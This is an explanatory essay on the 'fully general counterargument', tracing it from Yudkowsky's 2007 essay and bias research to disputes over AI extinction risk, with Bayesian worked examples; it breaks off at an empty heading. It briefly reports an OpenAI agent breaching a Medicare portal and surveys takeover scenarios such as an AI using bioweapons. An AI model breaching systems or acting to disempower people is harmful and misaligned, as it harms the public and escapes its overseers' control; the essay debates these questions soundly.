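# The fully general counterargument and its use in disputes over AI risk

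## What a fully general counterargument is and where the idea came from

A fully general counterargument is an argument that a person can use to discount any conclusion they dislike, whether or not the conclusion is true. "You only think that because you're biased" is a typical example. A critic could have said it about continental drift, which turned out to be right, or about canals on Mars, which did not exist, without giving any evidence about either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on human reasoning and the dangers of artificial intelligence, introduced the phrase in 2007, and the idea came from a worry about teaching people psychology. It is now a common charge in the dispute over AI risk, which here means the claim that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. People who argue that the risk is serious make the charge against some of the ways sceptics dismiss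 them, and some sceptics make a similar charge in return.

### The 2007 essay

Yudkowsky's *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People* appeared on the blog Overcoming Bias on 4 April 2007. It is a short essay about what happens when people learn that human judgement is unreliable. Much of it concerns calibration, which is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Yudkowsky once told his mother that when experts claim to be 99% confident, they are right only about 70% of the time. He hastily added that she should apply this to herself too, and she answered that it was great and she was going to use it all the time.

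The essay centers on an acquaintance who had learned the same lesson. He said experts were wrong so often that he preferred to assume things would continue as they had in the past. He then gave a long extrapolation of his own, which Yudkowsky thought complicated and highly questionable. If overconfidence was a reason to distrust the experts, it was also a reason to distrust this extrapolation, but the man did not mention it.

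Yudkowsky tried to help by telling him about disconfirmation bias, the habit of working harder to find flaws in unwelcome arguments than in welcome ones, and about how clever people can be especially good at it. The next time Yudkowsky said something he disliked, the man shook his head, sighed and accused him of being a sophisticated arguer, without identifying a flaw or any particular piece of sophistry. Yudkowsky wrote that the man "had acquired yet another Fully General Counterargument", because he was now misusing the lesson about bias to dismiss arguments he disliked.

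The wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site that grew out of this blogging, later defined the term as an argument that "can be used to discount any conclusion the arguer does not like". On this account, such an argument mainly harms the person using it, who can keep the same beliefs whatever new evidence arrives.

The fault lies in applying doubt selectively, not in doubt itself. A reader commenting on the essay took its point to be that people fail to generalise from other people's errors to their own. Yudkowsky replied that people do generalise, but only to the conclusions they dislike, and he thought this far worse than not generalising at all. Somebody who has never heard of calibration research is no worse off. Applying it to everyone, oneself included, makes a person more cautious overall, whereas the man in the essay had become harder to persuade without becoming more careful.

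A later LessWrong post, *List of Fully General Counterarguments*, gives more examples. One is the appeal to vagueness, the claim that no argument about real life can be sound because nothing in real life has a precise definition. Another is the "fallacy of grey", the step from "nothing is certain" to "everything is equally uncertain". A third is retreating to "everybody is entitled to their own opinion". The post recommends two general habits as remedies. The first is to start out somewhat gullible, on the theory that people who are easily persuaded at least get practice in changing their minds. The second is steelmanning, which means building the best version of an opponent's argument before answering it. Steelmanning seems the more useful of the two, because it forces critics to address what their opponent actually claims, which a fully general reply never requires. Both habits are meant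 for people tempted to use such a reply, and they do little to help a bystander decide whether to take one seriously.

### The experiments behind the warning

The essay relies on research about politics. In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, Taber and Lodge (2006) ran two experiments at Stony Brook University, with 126 and 136 students from introductory political science courses. They first measured each student's views on affirmative action or gun control. The student then chose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read from a screen that listed them in rows labeled by source, such as the National Rifle Association (NRA) or the Republican Party. In a second task, on the other issue, the student rated the strength of four arguments for and four against while the computer secretly recorded the reading time. The researchers repeatedly asked students to be even-handed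 and told them they would have to explain the controversy to other students. They also gave a seventeen-question quiz on American politics so they could compare the best-informed third of students with the worst-informed third.

The best-informed students took 70 to 75% of their arguments from groups on their own side. A knowledgeable opponent of stricter gun control would, on average, open six arguments from the NRA or the Republicans and two from the opposition. In the rating task, knowledgeable students and those with strong views spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with. The second experiment, in which students also wrote down their thoughts, suggests that they spent the extra time looking for faults, since almost all their thoughts about these arguments were attacks on them. Students who knew little or did not care much mostly rated the two sides about equally.

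This "sophistication effect" alarmed Yudkowsky because more knowledge seemed to give people more ammunition. But Taber and Lodge tested knowledge of civics, with questions such as what share of Congress it takes to override a presidential veto. They did not teach anybody about cognitive biases and then watch them argue. Yudkowsky himself made the step from "political knowledge can make people more partisan" to "knowing about biases can hurt people". The step is plausible, but his essay supports it with anecdote, not experimental results.

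Taber and Lodge were unsure how much of the students' behaviour was irrational. Someone who has thought hard about a subject has some reason to trust that thinking when they meet a contrary argument. A physicist, for example, ought to be more suspicious of a paper announcing a perpetual-motion machine than of a paper on friction. Taber and Lodge thought that scepticism became bias when it was unreasonably resistant to change, and especially when it led people to avoid information, but they doubted that experiments alone could establish where the boundary lies. Yudkowsky's complaint about imbalance therefore applies only when people's uneven doubt comes from what they would like to be true rather than from the evidence they already have.

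One of Taber and Lodge's findings now looks doubtful. They reported that reading a balanced set of arguments pushed people further apart. Among the best-informed students who rated arguments about affirmative action, attitudes became about 27% more extreme. They acknowledged that many earlier attempts to show such polarisation with direct before-and-after measures had failed. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) used three large survey experiments to look for a closely related effect, in which people move away from evidence that contradicts them. In the first, run in June 2016 shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, they showed a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans statistical evidence for gun control, statistical evidence against it, or nothing. Both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence, if they moved at all,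 and the other two experiments found no backlash either. Guess and Coppock point out that such averages could hide a few people who did move away from the evidence. Their experiments also used one-sided evidence rather than a balanced set of arguments, and their results don't challenge Taber and Lodge's findings about which arguments people choose to read and how long they spend attacking them. Still, the results count against the most pessimistic reading of the essay, since people who argue with unwelcome evidence may still shift a little towards it.

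A second line of research deals with the other half of the man's mistake, seeing overconfidence in the experts and none in himself. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether intelligence protects people from it. They compared the size of people's blind spots with their reported scores on the SAT, a college admissions test, their results on puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, and questionnaires about how much they enjoy hard thinking and how open they are to contrary views. People who scored higher on these measures did not have smaller blind spots, and if anything the more able participants had larger ones. Jonah Lehrer then wrote in the *New Yorker* that smart people are more prone to cognitive biases in general. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on LessWrong, corrected him by pointing out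 that West and his colleagues had said most biases are weaker in people of higher ability. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* considers the possibility that some of the able people who rate themselves less biased than average are right.

The blind spot has replicated well, but its explanation is less certain. That same paper found it again across eighteen biases and 1,057 participants, but raised doubts about whether it is a real failure of self-knowledge or partly a result of how experimenters asked the questions. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, also found that people attributed more bias to others than to themselves, but the gap faded when participants made predictions about both at once, so comparing the two directly seems to help.

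*Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026) reports the result closest to Yudkowsky's anecdote. In its experiments, participants judged themselves considerably less biased than an acquaintance they disliked, but no less biased than one they liked. Democrats and Republicans thought themselves somewhat less biased than their own side and much less biased than their opponents. If people find bias mainly in those they dislike, they will be ready to accuse a disliked person of bias regardless of what that person says.

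### A test, and some arithmetic

A bystander can ask of any reply whether it would be just as easy to make if the claim were true. If so, hearing it should not change anyone's view of the claim.

Probability theory gives the question an exact form. The likelihood ratio of an observation is how probable the observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here the observation is that somebody has made the reply. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds:

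new odds = old odds × P(reply, if the claim is true) ÷ P(reply, if the claim is false)

Suppose a listener gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and knows that its critics say "you're biased" against 90% of true claims and 90% of false ones. The ratio of those two rates is 1, so the accusation leaves the listener's estimate at 50%. If there were 200 claims, half of them true, the critics would accuse 90 true claims and 90 false ones, so half of the accused claims would be true.

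If the critics are more selective and say it against 30% of true claims and 60% of false ones, they accuse 30 true claims and 60 false ones out of the 200. The ratio is one half, so the odds that an accused claim is true fall to 1 to 2, or a 33% chance. The same words are now evidence against the claim because the critics use them more often when a claim is false.

In the second case, the critics' silence is also evidence. They spare 70 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones, so the chance that a spared claim is true rises to about 64%. In the first case they spare ten of each, so neither the accusation nor its absence changes a claim's chances. In general, a reply can lower a claim's chances only if its absence would have raised them, so the quickest way to spot a fully general counterargument is often to notice that nobody would have taken its absence as a good sign.

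Most real replies fall somewhere between the two cases. If critics make an accusation against 90% of true claims and 99% of false ones, a claim that began at 50% falls to about 48%, a change hardly worth mentioning. One commenter under the *List of Fully General Counterarguments* proposed adding "it's not proof, but it's weak Bayesian evidence" to the list, and another suggested asking for the numbers in response. That is fair, but usually nobody has the numbers, so the listener has to guess how often a critic would have said the same thing about a true claim. A listener who dislikes the critic can easily guess "always", so the test shows what the disagreement is about without settling it.

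The concept does show how to improve a reply. You can say "You're biased" to almost anyone. "You left out the eleven patients who got worse" is also an accusation of bias, but it would be hard to make against an honestly reported trial, and anyone with the data can check it.

### True replies that carry no information, and some related faults

A fully general reply can be true. The list includes the remark that a person's belief exists because of evolution. In some sense that is true, but it is equally true of every other belief, including the belief in evolution. Another commenter admitted to telling people that their view of the world is a product of the bubble they live in, which is true of nearly everyone on either side of nearly any argument. Arguing over whether such a reply is true therefore misses the complaint, which is that it applies just as well to other positions. The reply may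 still be useful. Saying that an opponent is a clever arguer who carefully selected the evidence refutes nothing, but if it is true, it is a good reason to look for evidence the opponent left out.

A related mistake, which philosophers named earlier, is the genetic fallacy, or judging a claim by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake, and anyone who rejected the structure for that reason would have been wrong about benzene. A reply like "you only believe that because of how you were brought up" has both faults, but an argument can be fully general without mentioning origins, as "nothing is certain" is. An argument about origins can also be decent evidence. "The man who told you that has lied to you twice this week" is an example, because people say it less often about honest men.

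An argument proves too much when the same reasoning would also establish something plainly false. In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury argued that God must exist, since a being than which nothing greater can be conceived would be less great if it did not exist. The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. As a commenter on the list noticed, a fully general counterargument always proves too much, since it would refute true claims as well as false ones. But an argument can prove too much without being a fully general counterargument. If Gaunilo was right, Anselm's argument proves too much, but it can't be used against every claim.

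Someone using a self-sealing argument treats every possible observation as agreeing with it. This protects a belief from the facts in much the same way that a fully general counterargument protects it from other people's arguments. One commenter gave the example of someone who believes the world was created, hears the evidence for evolution, and concludes that the world was created through evolution, so that the evidence now counts in favour of the belief. The commenter also noted that each fact absorbed this way adds a condition to the belief, which makes it less likely to be true to begin with.

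The last entry on the list is the charge itself, "the opponent is using fully general counterarguments". A commenter objected that this is a good thing to say when it is true, and that anyone wrongly accused can explain why their reply would not work against a true claim. The arithmetic partly supports the commenter. The charge is informative when someone makes it only against replies that really are indiscriminate, but someone who makes it against every unwelcome objection, including the ones about the eleven patients, is doing what the man in Yudkowsky's essay did.

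## The case that common dismissals of AI risk would dismiss any warning

Many replies to people who warn about AI risk don't depend on any facts about AI. Sceptics say that people have always predicted disaster, that the concern is a religion, or that those who spread it profit from it, and they could say any of this just as easily if the danger were real. When a sceptic offers nothing else, the charge that such replies would dismiss any warning is hard to answer. But sceptics often make these replies alongside an argument that does depend on facts about AI, and a listener has to judge the two separately.

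### "Doomers have always been wrong"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of AI news, has made this charge for years, mostly without using the term "fully general counterargument". He did use it in June 2024, when he passed on a point made by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry. The computer scientist Andrew Ng had objected to SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Mowshowitz reported that objections like Ng's were "fully general counterarguments against any regulation of frontier AI models at all", and that the parallel objection would apply to almost no other product. This use of the term is looser than Yudkowsky's, because it concerns what to do about a danger and covers only one kind of product. Marcus thinks predictions of human extinction are absurd, so the charge is not limited to people who warn of extinction.

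Mowshowitz makes this argument about technology's track record without using the phrase "fully general counterargument". Answering the economist Tyler Cowen in March 2023, he wrote that nobody can dismiss the problem by saying "tools have always worked out fine in the past". He agrees that nearly all past inventions were good, and thinks most of the technologies societies have suppressed would have been good too. But he objects that a printing press has no goals and cannot outthink its owner, so a long record of harmless printing presses is weak evidence about a machine that might have goals and outthink its owner.

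He complained about a dismissal similar to this one in *AI #156 Part 2* (2026). When he tries to discuss what AI will do in future, people answer as if it could only ever do what it does now. "It can't do that today" is true of every capability AI still lacks, so it can't help anyone tell which ones AI will eventually gain.

The slogan is sometimes backed by real evidence. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced his reasons. Under those narratives, he argued, the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, the leading models were clustering around similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different specialities. Anyone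 who expected a single company to pull far ahead should have become less confident, since these developments are less likely if one company is doing so.

Sacks's argument is not fully general, but it concerns only one route to disaster. Someone who fears that several companies will each build something they cannot control has no reason to be comforted that five of them are competing hard, and may be more worried. Sacks wrote "narratives" in the plural, which claimed more than his observations could support. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quoted his caveat that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

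In the same month, Mowshowitz thought that people were overreacting to a single product launch, that of GPT-5. In *GPT-5* (2025), he agreed that OpenAI had botched and overhyped the launch, and that the model was a smaller step than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He also pointed out that OpenAI had released at least three distinct models under the name, and that at least two of them were the best of their kind. A disappointing launch is some evidence about the pace of progress, but very little evidence about where progress will stop.

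### Coffee and the rising dose

In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to make sense of an argument he kept seeing. The latest example was a Twitter thread arguing that because people once feared coffee and we now know it is safe, AI will be safe too. He thought that, taken literally, this was like concluding that AI is a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish. But people he respected were making the argument, so he looked for a better interpretation.

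People who cite past false alarms to dismiss AI risk might mean that new technologies rarely go wrong, but they cite overpopulation and global cooling just as readily, and neither is a technology. They might instead mean that prophecies of doom always fail. But the people who worried about overpopulation did not expect everyone to die, and Alexander thought many warnings of mass death had come true, including those about AIDS and the Second World War. Neither reading explains why coffee is used as an example.

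Alexander then considered whether the example is meant to represent the many moral panics that came to nothing. But people have also ignored many dangers until the harm was done, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. Anyone who relies on the panics has to show that they outnumber the ignored dangers, and he doubted that anyone had.

On the most modest reading, the false alarm about coffee is one small piece of evidence among many. Alexander answers that its weight depends on how the critic found it. Suppose history holds a hundred alarms. A critic who looks for a false one will find it whether five or ninety-five of them were false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the example is worthless as evidence. If the critic had picked an alarm at random, it would be nineteen times as likely to be false if ninety-five were false than if five were. But critics don't pick their examples at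 random, and Alexander thought that even a random example would count for little compared with direct knowledge of a particular danger.

He also found this kind of argument on his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, tells how Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to make one. The story refutes anyone who is absolutely certain that superintelligence is impossible, but few people are. Experts have also been right to call many things impossible, such as perpetual motion.

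Alexander separately objects to dismissing warnings about dangers that grow. He imagines a patient who keeps raising the dose of an experimental drug. A doctor warns against each increase, but the patient feels fine every time, and after a few rounds the doctor looks foolish. It would still be a mistake to conclude that every dose is safe.

Each side is partly right. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless at any dose, and a 50% chance that it kills at some threshold, equally likely to be at any of the next ten steps. The first step carries a 5% risk of death. If the patient survives five steps, the chance that the drug is harmless rises from 50% to 67%, so the doctor should worry less about the drug. But the sixth step carries a 6.7% risk, higher than the first, because the threshold, if there is one, must be at one of the five remaining steps. After nine safe steps, the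 drug is 91% likely to be harmless, and the tenth step carries a 9% risk.

These figures hold only if the threshold could be anywhere. If drugs of this kind usually make people ill long before they kill them, five doses without symptoms would be much more reassuring. A sceptic can similarly argue that an AI system capable of catastrophe would cause smaller disasters first. This is a claim about how AI fails, and people could check it. The objection "You were wrong the last five times" doesn't address whether smaller disasters would come first.

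### "Nobody can know"

Cowen's case relied more on ignorance than on past false alarms. He held that nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, that "All the possibilities are distant", and that people should therefore go ahead with it. Alexander named this reasoning in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), arguing that not knowing whether something is safe is no reason to treat it as safe. At the time he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 33%, so he already thought people would probably avoid one, and being told that the future is uncertain gave him no reason to change his estimate. Mowshowitz said that if he were radically uncertain whether a plane would land safely, he would not get on it.

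Ignorance of this kind applies to good outcomes as much as bad ones, so Cowen needed other reasons to favor going ahead. He cited the value of economic growth and the fear that China would build the technology first, and a risk advocate has to answer both.

### Religion and science fiction

Critics have called environmentalism a religion too, but the label did not help anyone find out whether a particular chemical was thinning the ozone layer. It describes how believers look to outsiders, and a group can be solemn and tightly knit whether its claims are true or false.

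The religious label often accompanies an argument that doesn't depend on it. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, attacks the AI companies' "fixation on a coming machine god", but his evidence is that an OpenAI agent had breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. He argues that the real danger from AI is mundane security failures like this one, and that the fixation makes it worse. This argument bears on what companies should attend to now, but leaves open whether a greater danger comes later.

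A commenter on LessWrong made a more useful version of the comparison with religion. He wrote that persuasive arguments are not good evidence, since religions and scares about other technologies had them too, and asked what would be AI's equivalent of the Trinity test, the July 1945 explosion that proved the atomic bomb would work. A reader of Alexander's blog similarly complained that warnings about superintelligence resemble the biblical line that no man knows the day or the hour, because no date ever proves them wrong. Both were asking what observation would distinguish a true warning from a false one, and risk advocates can answer by naming one. When "it's a religion" means only that end-of-the-world movements have a poor record, it is the track-record argument and has the same strengths and weaknesses.

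Calling a warning "science fiction" works in much the same way. Mowshowitz's 2026 post quotes an outburst by Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, after his biographer asked him whether humanity was prepared for the risks of AI. Huang answered that this "cannot be a ridiculous sci-fi story", that he had not read Arthur C. Clarke's books, and that his company was full of serious people doing serious work. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914, decades before they were built. Most of what novelists imagine never happens, so the label may be weak evidence against a claim that rests only on a novel, but Huang did not address whether the warnings about AI rest only on fiction.

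Some dismissals don't address the belief that AI could cause extinction at all. Mowshowitz says that opponents have persuaded many lawmakers that concern about extinction is a marketing stunt, or that it somehow involves a "polycule", a group of people in overlapping romantic relationships. The romantic lives of risk advocates have no apparent bearing on what an AI system will do.

### Motives

The charge of motivated reasoning deserves more patience, because people with something to gain do mislead others and themselves. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes three versions of the charge against AI companies, which are accused of talking about danger to make their product sound powerful, to distract from harms such as plagiarism and water use, or to persuade governments to ban everyone except a few well-connected firms. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not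 from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes a wave of Twitter accounts urging people to follow the money, and accuses some of those promoting the message of having motives of their own.

Alexander tests the corporate story against evidence. If company profits explained the warnings, researchers without a stake should be less worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He adds that the heads of the companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed.

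This is good evidence against the idea of a corporate plot. It is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning in general, since an academic may also enjoy believing that their field will decide the fate of the world. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, grants that the worried experts are sincere but attributes their agreement to motivated reasoning and a general foreboding about the future. This kind of explanation is much harder to test. A critic who says that company staff want money, academics want importance and everyone else is gloomy has made a fully general accusation, because it discounts the testimony of anyone who is worried.

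Alexander also points out that biases come in opposing pairs. One person says people are known to worry too much, and another says they are known to ignore whatever is frightening or expensive to fix. Deciding which bias to correct for takes the same work as deciding whether the danger is real. People also see bias more readily in others than in themselves, a tendency called the bias blind spot, which is another reason to be careful when attributing a view to bias.

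Sceptics have a sound reply to part of this. A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something, though it has no bearing on an argument whose premises they can check. If a company says that alarming results in its laboratory justify new rules, but doesn't publish the results, it is fair to ask how the rules would benefit the company. Much of what the public hears about advanced AI is testimony of this sort, so risk advocates who treat every question about motive as a fallacy are asking for more trust than they would give other interested parties, such as tobacco companies.

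Marcus shows how to weigh testimony without dismissing it. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, said on television that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the prediction but first defended Coxon against people who had lied about how long he worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, so Marcus thought him well placed to report what people there believe. Other things Coxon said were speculative or outside his expertise. A listener who follows Marcus can trust Coxon's account of what people at the companies believe and still want an argument for his five-year prediction.

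### Pinker and Alexander

The longest recent dispute over when criticism becomes dismissal is between Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker. In a post on X on 20 September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. He accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that people who warn about AI risk are afraid only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that they are paranoid.

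In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate because, he said, such contests reward put-downs and are a poor way to find the truth. He apologised for any inadvertent offence and said he had never called Alexander names. He still called most of the scenarios preposterous, including the one in which an AI built to make paperclips uses human bodies as raw material, but he distinguished attacking an idea from attacking a person.

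Pinker is right about the distinction, and under it the word "preposterous" is acceptable but remarks about sex and lifestyle are not, whoever made them first. Those remarks are also the purest dismissals in the exchange, because they could be used against anything a man with unusual domestic arrangements said, true or false. Calling something "preposterous" without giving reasons is a milder form of the same fault, but Pinker did give reasons.

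Pinker's main objection is that risk advocates treat intelligence as a single quantity that runs from animals through people to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism "good at solving some problems but not others", and it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* contains an earlier email exchange between the two, which grew out of Hanania's argument that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. None of these arguments could be used to dismiss a warning about an asteroid or a virus.

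Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and then answered this argument on its merits. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to expect the improvement to stop just short of human ability. He also returned to his 2022 dispute with Pinker. Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies are on a table after somebody puts down two and adds one. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, and by his account Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an OpenAI model slightly beyond GPT-6 has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow.

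Pinker's argument was specific enough to lead to a guess, and the guess was wrong. That counts against his claim that being good at some problems is little evidence of being good at others, as does Alexander's observation that the AI systems best at translation also tend to be best at sonnets and political forecasting. The wrong guess is much weaker evidence against the point about experiments. A machine can solve a problem in mathematics without acting on the physical world, whereas designing a working weapon or running a factory requires trials that take time and can fail. It is still unclear how far intelligence can replace such trials.

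Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, returned to the subject at much greater length on 23 November. He opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast Alexander helped write, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and noted that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker as calling such numbers "moods with decimal points". That objection would apply to any estimate for an unprecedented event, including a very low one, so sceptics who rely on it cannot call the risk negligible either.

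Shermer (2026), *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, a podcast interview with Pinker, covers, among other topics, the better question of whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Many accounts of AI risk depend on some version of the claim that it does, so a good argument that it doesn't would seriously weaken them. Robbins, who scores the two men in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, thinks they agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. They still disagree about what kind of thing the machine is, and talk of lifestyles or religion cannot settle that.

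### Objections that deny a particular step

Many sceptical arguments would not dismiss every warning. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts them by where each departs from the usual case for AI risk while granting the rest. "Fizzlers" doubt that AI will become capable enough. "How-skeptics" doubt that even a very capable AI could defeat humanity, and "why-skeptics" doubt that it would try. "Solvabilists" expect people to find a way to make it safe. "Anthropociders" accept that humanity might lose its place and do not mind. Apart from the last group, who disagree about values, each of these sceptics would be wrong if a particular claim about AI or people's ability to control it turned out to be true, so the charge of dismissing any warning does not apply to them.

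A person can also create a fully general counterargument by using specific arguments one after another. Somebody might say one year that AI will never write good software, the next that software is harmless, and later that engineers will surely fix whatever goes wrong. Each of these arguments is specific and might be sound. But if the failure of one never changes how worried that person is, together they work as a fully general counterargument. Mowshowitz endorses the observation that many people are optimistic about the outcome because they expect little of the technology. Their reasoning implies that more capable AI should change their minds, and a listener can check whether it does.

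## What a record of failed warnings is worth

Sceptics have a good answer to the charge that they would dismiss any warning. When they point out that predictions of doom usually fail, they are citing a base rate, which is how often claims of a given kind have turned out true. A bank uses a base rate when it considers how many new restaurants close within a few years before lending to one, and a patent office uses one when it rejects a perpetual-motion machine. If calling an argument fully general were enough to defeat a base rate, the restaurant owner and the inventor could give the same reply, and so could anyone else facing an unfavourable record.

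Unlike "you're biased", a poor record can't be cited against everything. Hurricane warnings, for example, don't nearly always fail. Within a group of similar warnings, though, the record counts equally against each one. If one doomsday warning in a hundred were correct, a critic could cite the other ninety-nine against it as easily as against any of the false ones. The record can help a listener decide how worried to be on first hearing a warning, but it can't show whether that warning is better than the ones before it.

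### A century of alarm

*Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (Mueller 2026), a short essay by a political scientist, puts the fear of AI at the end of a hundred-year list of alarms. After the First World War, in which armies used poison gas on a large scale, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Armies hardly used gas in the Second World War. Soon after that war, the diplomat Joseph Grew called a war with the Soviet Union certain, and the historian Arnold Toynbee expected wars to go on getting worse. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau predicted a nuclear world war and added, "I do not believe that anything can be done to prevent it." Later alarms were about Japan, China and terrorism, and then AI.

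These warnings are better evidence than the old scare about coffee, because several of the people who gave them were eminent and well informed, and they were talking about mass death from new weapons. They were plainly too confident. It is harder to say how wrong they were about the danger itself, since an estimate of a one-in-three chance of nuclear war might have been right even though no war happened.

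Deciding which warnings failed also takes some judgement. Mueller treats the prediction about European civilisation as a failure, but Scott Alexander counts the Second World War as a case where warnings of mass death came true. Each has a point, since European civilisation survived but tens of millions of people died.

### The Ponzi scheme

In his March 2024 dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, Yudkowsky attacked people who extrapolate from a clean record and refuse to think any further. The spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money, tells an audience to ignore theories because past investors got back 144% of their money after two years. His opponent answers that any forecast needs a theory to get from the past to the future, and that "AI hasn't destroyed us yet" is as poor a guide to superintelligence as the early payments are to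 the scheme's future returns.

A physicist who posts as titotal replied that a real empiricist would look beyond the fraudster's payments, notice that the returns were unusually high, ask what could produce them, and look up how often such offers had turned out to be Ponzi schemes. Another commenter argued that people who offer deals like this have usually been cheats, so this one probably is too. In this case the base rate is a good reason not to invest, and anyone who rejected base rates on principle would have to ignore it.

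titotal thought that Yudkowsky had beaten an argument few serious sceptics rely on. A better sceptic would observe that clever AI developers have wrongly predicted human-level AI before, and that clever people have wrongly predicted the collapse of society. This sceptic would also ask whether an AI has any realistic physical means of destroying humanity and whether AI systems have shown hostility, and would then weigh the answers against the case for worry. The past predictions are only part of this, and the answers to the other two questions can change as AI does.

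One commenter listed some respectable arguments that sound like the spokesman's. One is that if today's AI systems are fairly easy to steer, that is some evidence that later ones will be too. The commenter thought people would be right to worry more if developers could barely control even weak systems. This argument is therefore not a fully general counterargument. The commenter also half agreed that abstract reasoning has a poor record and so deserves little trust when it predicts that AI will scheme against people, but added that the same applies to abstract reasoning that predicts AI won't.

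Mueller complains that people who now give a 10% chance of extinction within a decade are cagier than Morgenthau, because if humanity is still here they can say they were 90% right. He is correct that one decade would settle little. Someone split evenly between a 10% risk and no risk would still give the 10% figure a 47% chance after surviving the decade. But being hard to refute doesn't make a forecast wrong. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky compares a person who thinks a coin is fair with one who thinks it always lands heads. A single toss can refute only the second person, but that is no reason to believe the coin always lands heads.

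### What the arithmetic allows

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for forecasting from a record when nothing else is known. If a certain outcome has happened *s* times in *n* cases, then

chance that it happens next time = (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

The rule follows from treating every long-run success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at the start. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so a run of failures never brings the estimate down to zero. After 20 false doomsday warnings, the rule gives the next one a 1 in 22 chance of being true, or about 4.5%. After 98, the chance is 1 in 100.

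Suppose a listener starts from that 1% and then learns of evidence that is 20 times as likely if the new warning is true as if it is false. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by this likelihood ratio gives 20 to 99, or a chance of about 17%. A listener who ignored the record and started from 50% would end at about 95%, so the record still makes a large difference. Moving from 1% to even odds would take evidence 99 times as likely if the warning is true as if it is false.

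A sceptic who hears the new evidence and answers "but these warnings always fail" is counting the record twice, because the 17% already accounts for all 98 failures. Applying the odds of 1 to 99 again would cut it to 0.2% without any new fact. The sceptic can instead argue that the evidence is weaker than it looks. If it is only twice as likely when the warning is true as when it is false, for example, the chance rises from 1% to 2%.

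These estimates treat the warnings as independent draws from the same pool, as a commenter on the dialogue pointed out. But on Mueller's list, Grew, Toynbee and Morgenthau all expected another great war, so when it didn't come, all three were wrong together. Grouping the list by danger leaves about five failures: the war that would end European civilisation, the third world war, Japan, China and terrorism. Laplace's rule then gives the next warning a 1 in 7 chance of being right, or 14%.

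The list can't easily be made much longer by going further back. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) dates the first technological apocalypse with a popular following to just after the First World War. Earlier intellectuals had worried that industrial civilisation would collapse when coal ran out, but the public took almost no notice. Because the record is so short, much of the 14% comes from Laplace's starting assumption, which would give a doomsday warning a 50% chance of being right if nobody had ever made one before. A listener who finds that absurd should start with a lower figure, which would also bring the 14% down.

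### Whether the earlier alarms were false

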